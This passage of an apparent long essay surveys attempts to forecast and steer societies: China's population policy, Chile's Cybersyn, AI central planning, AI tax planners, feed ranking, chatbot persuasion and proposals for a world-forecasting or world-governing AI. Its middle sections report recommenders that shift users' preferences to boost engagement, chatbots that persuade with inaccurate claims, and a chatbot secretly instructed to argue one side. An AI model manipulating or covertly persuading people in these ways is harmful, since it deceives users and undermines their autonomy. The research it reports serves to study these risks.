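The forecast was at fault mainly because it didn't compare the policies under debate. Leaders needed a causal forecast of how a one-child policy would differ from Liang's two-child policy, including the hardship each would cause families. Song gave them a conditional forecast of what would happen if families had three children, and its frightening total made almost any restriction look reasonable. Better arithmetic or a faster computer would not have fixed this.

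The case for the goal was even weaker, because no projection could show that 700 million was the right number of people. That depends on future technology and on what later generations value. Ford (2026), in *China*, cites United Nations figures indicating that, at the current rate, China's population could fall to 800 million by 2100. That is close to what Song's group wanted, though about twenty years later, and the government is now trying to prevent it. China Leadership Monitor estimates that the government's efforts to encourage births cost about $25.8 billion in a single year. A government steering towards a target a century away has to be right about what later governments will want, as well as about how to reach the target.

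The government corrected its methods long before it abandoned the limit itself. In 1984, within five years of the policy's start, it relaxed the rules after villagers resisted, which reduced the harm. But it kept a limit for about 25 years after fertility had fallen to replacement level. Feedback control depends on good measurements, and the policy had made birth data unreliable, since parents hid children to escape fines and officials hid them to protect their careers. Low reported fertility could therefore mean that couples wanted few children or that they were hiding them, and defenders of the policy could treat it as a reason to continue. Ageing was also slow to appear. By the time a fall in births reduces the number of workers, the smaller generation is already deciding whether to have children.

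The mathematical model assumed that the state could raise the birth rate as well as lower it. The state could prevent births by force, but it has not been able to increase them with permission and money, so an earlier correction would have helped far more than a late one. Much of East Asia has also failed to raise births, so the one-child policy is not the only reason. But the plan needed women to go back to having two children after the first generation. If they keep having one, the imaginary country in the table has 438 million people after 75 years, instead of the 750 million its planners expected.

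## Project Cybersyn and whether computers can plan an economy

China's planners set a target a century away and learned slowly how their policy was working. Nearly a decade earlier, Chile's government had tried to manage its state industries by correcting problems quickly, using figures that factories sent in every day. Salvador Allende, a socialist who became president in 1970, was taking over companies faster than his officials could learn to run them. By the end of 1971, the state owned all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) notes that fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year had been on the government's list, because workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes.

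Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer specialised in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and had applied it to the steel industry. He arrived in November 1971 and began designing what became Project Cybersyn.

### Daily figures and rising alerts

Chile's economic statistics normally took six months to collect. Flores and Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer, so they relied on telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the previous government had left 400 of them in storage. Engineers visited the nationalised plants, drew flowcharts of production and chose about five indicators for each, such as energy use or raw materials. They also counted absent workers as a measure of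 "social unease". Each firm was to send its figures to Santiago once a day.

A program called Cyberstride discarded every figure within its normal range. It then used Bayesian statistics, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, to estimate what kind of change the remaining figures showed. If a plant that usually makes 100 tonnes a day reports 80, the drop may be a one-off. If it reports 80 again the next day, a lasting drop becomes more likely. Reports of 80, 75 and 70 on successive days suggest a continuing decline.

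The system was designed to send an alert first to the firm's manager, who would have a fixed time to solve the problem. If the manager failed, the alert would go to the committee for that industry, then to CORFO's general management, and finally to senior officials, who would meet in an operations room with seven chairs and walls of screens. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent the results straight to CORFO without notifying the firms' managers.

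Beer's team also began building an economic simulator, CHECO, so that officials could try out policies before adopting them. It used software from Jay Forrester, whose method was also used to build the World3 model. When the simulator's results matched national statistics poorly, the team blamed the delay in the data. CHECO never got past the experimental stage, so nobody established whether the model itself was wrong.

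### Why Beer wanted factories to run themselves

Beer built on the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Under this law, a controller needs as much variety as the system it controls, where variety means the number of different states a system can be in.

Suppose each of ten factories always has one of three problems (no power, no materials or too few workers), and each problem needs a different remedy. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of problems across the factories. A ministry with 100 standard plans for the whole industry can deal fully with at most 100 of them. But if each factory's manager knows the three remedies, the managers can together deal with all 59,049, and the ministry doesn't need to know which remedies they are using.

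Local control also leaves people at the centre with fewer problems to handle. If 100 firms each send five figures a day, the centre receives 500. If the filter flags 2% of these and managers solve four-fifths of the problems in time, only two a day are escalated. Giving managers too little time means the centre takes over decisions it understands poorly, while giving them too much lets the damage spread. Beer called setting these limits "designing freedom".

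The scheme works best when firms have separate problems. A national strike sets off alarms everywhere at once, and no factory manager can resolve it.

### The October strike and the coup

In October 1972, truck owners began a strike that threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre, where officials received about 2,000 telex messages a day reporting which roads were open and where fuel and materials were short. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government, while 40,000 others were on strike. The government survived, and Medina concludes that the network helped.

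Most of this evidence comes from people who built or used the network. Workers and neighbourhood groups also organised their own deliveries, and nobody knows how the government would have managed with telephones alone. The part of Cybersyn that proved useful was also the simplest. People sent messages and others acted on them, without needing the statistical filter or the simulator.

After the strike, officials wrote a daily report on the economy using figures that were a few days old rather than six months old. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, about 27% of nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue. But faster data helps a government only if it can act on the data, and Cybersyn offered no remedy for inflation, black markets or the American squeeze on credit. During a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the network showed which roads were open but couldn't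 stop attacks on the trucks that used them.

Flores came to think that technology could do little about problems of this size. Beer wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption, and to put meters in homes so that people could register pleasure or displeasure at televised political speeches. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government. Allende died that day, and the military later dismantled the operations room. Nobody can know whether a finished Cybersyn would have raised production, or whether its simulator would have forecast anything.

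There is better evidence on whether the system was giving workers more control, as Beer and Allende intended. Engineers were supposed to model factories with the workers, but they often ignored the workers and dealt with management. One member of the team wrote to Beer that people accepted the work only as a way to achieve "a more effective traditional management". Beer warned that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if others took them without the rest of the design. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

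### The equations and the numbers in them

Cybersyn monitored production but did not calculate what Chile should produce. Economists had argued for fifty years about whether any planner could. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owns all the means of production, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and planners cannot compare costs. A bridge might take either 10 tonnes of steel and 100 days of labour, or 6 tonnes and 200 days. If a tonne of steel is worth 30 days of labour, the second design is cheaper (380 days' worth of labour against 400). If it is worth 20, the first is cheaper (300 against 320). To choose between them, the planner needs to know what steel is worth in other uses, as well as how to build bridges.

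In theory, a planner could find such values by solving a system of equations for supply and demand. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that there would be far too many equations. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought answering Hayek and Robbins had become much simpler: "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer". He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that causes real booms and slumps before it reaches a solution. He also argued that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, because such investment changes the conditions that set prices. But he conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer, and he would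 have kept the market for consumer goods.

The computing problem has since become much easier. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations, so a million equations need roughly 7 × 10¹⁷, or about a second's work for the fastest supercomputers. But the number of equations depends on how finely the planner describes the economy. A million products in a thousand towns on each day of the year make 365 billion unknowns, and the same method would need about a billion years. Better methods save work because most of these goods hardly affect one another, and planners can also group similar goods together. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek objects that statistics are compiled by this kind of grouping, which loses differences of place and quality that may determine what someone should do.

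Even in a small system, a planner can solve the equations correctly and still set the wrong price if the inputs are wrong. Suppose that at price p people want 120 − 2p loaves and bakers will supply 4p. The right price is 20, at which people buy 80 loaves. A planner who thinks bakers will supply only 3p will set the price at 24, however fast the computer is. People then want 72 loaves but bakers make 96, so a quarter of the bread goes to waste.

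Hayek argued that such numbers depend on "the particular circumstances of time and place", known to people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which cargo steamers will sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. And some of it doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell something. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The example is better support for the need for experiments than for markets, because a state could also fund trial products. But a state would have to choose whom to back and be willing to close the failures, whereas a private investor who backs a bad idea runs out of money.

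Planning also faces a problem of incentives, which is separate from the problem of knowledge. A factory manager who can make 100 units may report a capacity of 80 to get an easy target. The manager could easily send the true figure by telex but has a reason not to, just as Chinese officials had reasons to hide births. Planners may have bad motives too. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. The famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation.

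### What changes if AI can learn what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data.

Their model concerns who should own what, for example in a chain of cafés. A contract can't specify how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes, so the manager's effort depends partly on what he or she would still earn after a split with the chain. If only the manager has this knowledge, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager. It is then best for the manager to own the ovens, since ownership encourages learning and headquarters loses nothing. If AI can extract the same knowledge from sales records and transcripts, headquarters can own both the ovens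 and the knowledge, and gain from running the cafés as one system.

Let α be the share of the value of extra effort that a manager could obtain without headquarters, and λ the factor by which central coordination multiplies that value. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can follow only 20 cafés will take control if coordination multiplies the value of effort by at least about 7.6. If it can follow all 100, the required factor falls to about 1.5. Greater processing capacity can therefore move control to the centre even if coordination is no more valuable than before.

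Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs in American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out samples. These trends fit the argument, but they began long before modern AI and have other possible causes. A large retailer also buys at prices set in outside markets, and loses customers if it plans badly. Its success therefore doesn't answer Mises, who was asking about an economy without markets for the means of production.

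In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. Much of a franchise's hard-to-copy skill, in marketing or supply chains, is at headquarters, while a manual already spells out many of the local decisions. A café owner with a good AI system might forecast demand as well as the chain does and no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides for a talk on the paper, add that single AI agents have tended to outperform complicated teams of agents, though this is true of 2025 software and may not last. Much will depend on whether the best AI systems are widely available, which also affects who holds political power.

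Cosmos Institute objects, more basically, that a machine cannot acquire the judgement of, say, a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something. This argument is risky because Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute's stronger argument is that people change their behaviour and wants in response to a plan, so the economy that the planner modelled no longer exists. Better sensors do not solve this problem, which is similar to the one the Lucas critique identifies in economic policy.

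Copying local knowledge may also reduce its supply. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who learn about their own circumstances and, in doing so, add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice gives each person less reason to make the effort, so shared knowledge grows more slowly. In the extreme case, according to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This is a theoretical possibility, and the model doesn't measure how likely it is. Still, it is a weakness in any plan to run the cafés from data on what their managers once knew, because tastes change and the managers would have less reason to keep up with them.

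### AI planners that set taxes

Researchers have begun to let AI design economic policy for simulated populations. In *LLM Economist*, an AI planner reads a summary of simulated workers' earnings and actions, then proposes income tax rates based on the American federal brackets. The workers adjust for a simulated year before the planner revises the rates. The planner's taxes produced about as much social welfare as a standard method from the economist Emmanuel Saez. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set taxes that reduced inequality among simulated households without substantially lowering productivity.

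Matching Saez's method is a real achievement for a planner that works in ordinary language, but the calculation is the easy part of tax policy. In Saez's approach, the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + ae), where a measures how quickly the number of earners falls as incomes rise at the top, and e measures how strongly people's reported income responds to tax. With a = 1.5, this rate is 73% if e is 0.25 and 57% if e is 0.5. Economists disagree about e. A simulation gives a value of e only for its simulated workers, and the simulated people in the studies described earlier were least reliable when making choices about money.

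A planner also needs a goal. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which treats planning as a computing task, assumes that the authorities already know what they want produced and does not address how they decide. Even if the tax planners knew e exactly, someone would still have to decide how much output a country should give up for greater equality.

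## Feed-ranking algorithms and persuasive chatbots: steering opinion at scale

Social media companies now get the kind of signal that Stafford Beer wanted from meters in Chilean homes. They collect billions of people's clicks, shares and viewing time, and use them to choose what each person sees next. Chatbots can argue with each user separately. Most of the tools needed to steer a society by changing its opinions are already in place. Researchers can measure these tools' effects unusually well because they can randomly assign people to see different things.

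### How a feed can change its users

A recommendation system usually predicts how likely a user is to click on or watch each item, then shows the likeliest ones first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that such a system, like the influential forecasters described earlier, can become more accurate by making its users easier to predict. For example, inflammatory news might drive away moderate readers and make the remaining readers want more of it.

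Ordinary training gives a recommender little incentive to change its users, because it scores each prediction separately and changing users only helps with later predictions. Krueger and colleagues showed how a developer might create that incentive by accident. They simulated a news site whose readers grew more interested in whatever topic the site put first. They trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. This tuning made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Nobody had rewarded the recommenders for changing readers, but those that happened to do so scored better, so the tuning method copied them.

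A system rewarded for engagement over a long period has a more direct incentive to change what people like. Suppose someone watches gardening videos for five minutes each and political videos for three, but each political video makes them watch the next one for half a minute longer, up to a maximum of ten minutes. A system that maximises time spent on the next video will always show gardening and get 100 minutes from 20 videos. A system that maximises the total over all 20 will show only politics and get 147.5 minutes. If it maximised the total over only five videos, it would show gardening, so the incentive to change the person's tastes comes from the longer horizon.

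Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences in ways that made their choices more predictable. It scored 7.5 for engagement, compared with 5.7 for a short-sighted recommender. Judged by users' original preferences, however, its choices were worth about zero, compared with 2.0 for the short-sighted one. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less.

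Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies estimate such shifts before releasing a recommender, and penalise it for moving users away from "safe" preferences, which could be those they started with or those they would develop with a random feed. In the simulation, the penalty raised the value of the choices, judged by users' original preferences, to 6.2. But it also cut engagement by about 30%, which a company paid by advertisers might not accept. The penalty can also discourage good changes, such as a growing interest in science. Both simulations assumed that content changes people, so they can't show how much real feeds change them.

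### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much a platform can change its users, building on the work on performative prediction. It is

P = the maximum, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over users of E[dist(z, z_f)].

Here z is a current fact about a user, such as minutes of political video watched per week, and z_f is the same fact if the firm takes action f. The function dist measures the gap between them, and E is the expected value. If a firm could rank its feed in three new ways, which would change weekly viewing by an average of 2, 5 and 9 minutes per person, its performative power would be 9, the largest of the three.

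Performative power doesn't measure the direction of changes in behaviour. A ranking that makes half the users watch nine minutes more and the other half nine minutes less also scores 9, although average viewing stays the same. A firm with high performative power can therefore change people's behaviour, but may not be able to steer it towards a chosen goal.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering. Steering can improve on ordinary prediction by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how strongly its error depends on users' data. In their model, two competing firms with interchangeable services can have no performative power, because users would leave a firm that demanded more of them. If the firms collude, they can regain a monopoly's power. Real platforms are hardly interchangeable, since a user who leaves one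 may lose touch with friends there.

### What feed experiments have found

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments published in 2023. One, with more than 20,000 users on each platform, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments on Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and also found no effect on opinions.

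Ranking may have more political influence than this suggests. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political views, as on Meta's platforms. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change in either case.

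The ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in those people's chronological feeds too. Switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed a person would have had without it. Because of this path dependence, an experiment that removes an algorithm may miss much of its initial effect.

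The result for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed. Only a quarter of participants had done so, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone intended the conservative shift. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter (now X) introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

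*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the effect of deliberately reordering the feeds of 1,256 American users of X with a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving high-scoring posts down in some users' feeds and adding more of them to others' feeds.

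Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American partisan hostility. That national change has lasted, but they measured their effects only the day after the experiment. The confidence interval for the warmer group is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience on X, and the researchers found no significant drop in engagement. A platform could probably make the same change without losing much engagement or attracting much attention.

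### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer a user's particular objection, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement with a policy by about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

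Several changes made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that another model rated most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

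The small gain from tailoring is surprising because many people feared AI would persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. Instead, models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

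The false claims may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer might be able to build a chatbot that is both persuasive and accurate, but training it only to persuade does little to make it accurate.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested short conversations with chatbots before national elections. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbots moved people in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even when the choice was between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because their information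 is better on some subjects than on others.

AI can now also be more persuasive than experts in written conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against AI matched it, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides.

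Changing people's stated opinions may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments with 14,779 people, they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A campaign that chose a chatbot for its effect on opinion polls might therefore miss the one that is best at getting people to act.

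### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject they might never have raised. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

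The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

The main obstacle was finding a natural point in a conversation to bring up a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen it mention the idea. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end only 60% had seen a mention. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap between this chatbot and the open conversation. Even if the entire effect came from those 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect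 of the open conversation. Brief remarks that avoid suspicion seem to persuade much less than an argument does.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that the public and regulators could then respond. This is reassuring about hidden attempts on one issue, but people also ask chatbots directly about politics. When the same team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present social media favourably, participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. A biased chatbot may therefore have more influence over people who ask it questions.

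### Opinions that fade and choices that last

In the 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* remained after more than a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements were still shifted after two weeks, but it had only about fifty participants.

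Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. After a year without another conversation, almost nothing is left. If the person has the same conversation every month and it always works equally well, the shift levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. A persuader can hold opinion away from where it would otherwise settle only by repeating the conversations. Repeated conversations may also become less effective. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effect of hidden persuasion grew over the eight weeks.

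A temporary shift in opinion can have lasting results if people act on it before it fades. Someone who follows an activist on X because of the algorithm keeps seeing that activist's posts. A vote counts for a whole term of office, even if the voter has second thoughts a week later. In a two-way election split 50.4% to 49.6%, persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from the leading candidate to the other could reverse the result. But choosing the winner is much easier than choosing where the country will be in 20 years, which also depends on what the winner does and how everyone else responds.

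### Rival persuaders

Several persuaders may largely cancel each other out. If one party's chatbot moves a million people by two points and another's moves them back, average opinion ends where it started, though people may have heard many false claims from both. Rivals can probably get the technology, too. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, and an ordinary laptop could run it.

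People can also become harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief teaching about AI offers some protection.

Competition offers less protection against the owner of a feed or chatbot, because the owner decides which arguments users see. Rivals can buy advertisements or build their own services, but they cannot change the owner's ranking. A few popular chatbots with similar training might also push users in the same direction without any agreement between their makers, and their biases would then add up.

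### When everyone's feed changes at once

Most of these experiments compare individuals living in the same society. A person with a chronological feed still talks to friends who have ranked feeds, reads journalists who use them, and votes for politicians who tailor their posts to the ranking. If the algorithm has changed all of these people, both groups feel the effect, and comparing them won't reveal it. Hardt and colleagues' proposal to estimate performative power from existing experiments has the same problem, because their method assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect another.

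Suppose a new ranking directly moves each person's opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, and people also move by half the average shift among their friends. In an experiment on a few scattered users, hardly any of their friends have the new ranking, so the researchers measure 0.12. If everyone gets it, the total shift x satisfies x = 0.12 + 0.5x, so it is 0.24, twice the measured effect. But if people instead move in the opposite direction by half their friends' average shift, the total is only 0.08. The experiment on scattered users would measure about 0.12 in both cases.

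Social influence could also make the outcome less predictable, as it did in the Music Lab worlds. A ranking that favours some new activists over others might make a few of them famous, but the platform might not be able to predict which ones, or what they would later demand.

Researchers could learn more by changing the feed for everyone in randomly chosen towns and comparing those towns with others. The comparison would still miss effects on national politicians and the national press, because those reach every town. Outside researchers would also need the platform's help to run such an experiment on a large scale, while the platform can change its ranking at any time without telling them.

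## Proposals for an AI that forecasts or manages the whole world

Some people have proposed AI systems designed solely to forecast the world's future or to direct it. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a forecasting system that would collect predictions from people, institutions and AI models all over the world. They fear that uncontrolled AI, ever faster economic growth and environmental damage could reach a crisis at about the same time, and they think humanity needs a way to foresee it.

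### A search engine for the future

The system would begin with a registry where anyone, including an AI agent, could enter a prediction. Each entry would give the claim, date, place, probability, conditions and evidence in machine-readable form, and would list the earlier predictions it relies on. A large simulation would then combine the entries into several consistent futures. Weather services already do something similar when they run dozens of simulations from slightly different starting points and correct them as measurements arrive. Users could ask for the most likely future, or describe a scenario and see what might follow from it. The system would restart periodically. Each time, it would gather new facts from the internet, close the predictions that events had settled, drop obsolete ones and recompute the rest, keeping a dated copy of its earlier forecasts.

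The registry is the easiest part to build and may be the most useful. Muehlhauser could learn little from the forecasts of the 1960s because so many lacked clear terms and probabilities. A registry that required both would let researchers in 2050 learn more from today's forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone asking about Beijing's weather and rush-hour traffic on the evening of 5 July 2050, about 8,600 days away. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they will double about 4,300 times by then. Under the horizon formula, today's measurement error would have to be about 10¹²⁹⁴ times smaller than the error the user could accept. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The best possible answer would therefore describe the climate, giving the usual range of early July temperatures for a given amount of warming and how often it rains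 on such evenings.

Traffic is a little easier to forecast, because 5 July 2050 is a Tuesday and demographers can estimate how many people of working age China will have. But traffic also depends on how many of them still commute and what vehicles they use, and so on inventions that nobody can foresee. Zhang and colleagues would attach a range of probabilities and some alternative scenarios to every answer. If the ranges reflected the real uncertainty, the query would do no harm, but they would be so wide that the answer would add little to a base rate.

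A detailed "predicted world" could mislead people more, because people tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail makes it less likely to be entirely right. If it contains twenty independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all twenty are right is about 1%. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a faulty simulator would produce many confident errors at once, and they want to score simulators the same way as forecasters.

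### Scoring claims that nobody can check yet

Few people will work hard on a forecast if the reward comes in 2050. Zhang and colleagues borrow a solution from futures markets, where traders settle gains and losses daily at the current price. The platform would score long-range forecasts at intervals, using interim indicators and the opinions of later forecasters, and people could sell their positions before the outcome was known.

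They admit that the comparison fails in an important way. The price of a wheat contract has to meet the price of real wheat on the delivery date, which limits what traders will pay beforehand. Nothing similar constrains the price of a claim about 2050. Suppose an event really has a 10% chance, but the consensus stays at 50% until 2049. A forecaster who gives 10% will have a squared error of 0.16 at every interim scoring, while one who repeats the consensus will have none. The better forecaster would therefore get worse scores for more than twenty years.

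To help with this, they suggest peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers against one another when the truth is unavailable. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the group expected. This can give people a reason to report what they think even if it is unpopular. But the method can't show whether their beliefs are true, and if most of them consult the same AI model, they will share its mistakes.

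Zhang and colleagues call this danger "cognitive monoculture". Because averaging cannot cancel shared errors, they would pay more for forecasts that differ from the rest and require several competing simulators. Paying for difference works only if forecasts are also tested for accuracy, since otherwise random guesses could earn the extra pay. The platform could run such a test on questions that resolve within months, although skill on those may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead. Competing simulators are a better safeguard, because users would see when they disagree and know that the answer is uncertain. But if their builders all used the same data and language models, the simulators might agree and still be wrong.

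Reflexivity is harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues worry that a gloomy forecast from a trusted platform could cause panic or resignation and so come true. They would phrase forecasts as conditionals, such as what will happen if nobody acts, and show several scenarios side by side. One advantage is that a government can act on a conditional warning and prevent the disaster without proving the warning wrong. But nobody can then score the warning, because its condition never held. A government choosing between policies would also still need causal forecasts.

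Their last remedy is for the platform to represent a planetary "collective consciousness" that belongs to no person or institution and "should be the final arbiter of the future's direction". But forecasts record what people expect, which is often not what they want. Most forecasters might predict a war that nearly all of them oppose. Zhang and colleagues warn that whoever controls the body that represents what Rousseau called the "general will" can claim to embody it, so they would let anyone audit the platform, run a rival version or leave with the data. They acknowledge that how the public could check that the platform represents people faithfully is an open problem.

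### Proposals that would act

Other proposals give an AI power as well as information. According to *What is lock-in*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in 2005 for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. The main attraction of a singleton is that, with no rivals, it could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how the agency would use its power.

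In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for such an AI called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making the moral opinions of the AI's builders permanent, since an AI built to serve the opinions of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery.

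To carry out this plan, the AI would need a causal forecast of how people's wishes would change if they learned far more than anyone now knows. Nobody could score that forecast, because those better-informed people will never exist. The order in which they learned things might also matter, as the early draws did for the urn, and then there would be no single set of wishes to find. The AI could act only on wishes that appear in every order, but there might be few of them. Yudkowsky has since treated the plan as an ideal to aim for once people know how to align an AI (make it pursue what they intend), rather than as a first project.

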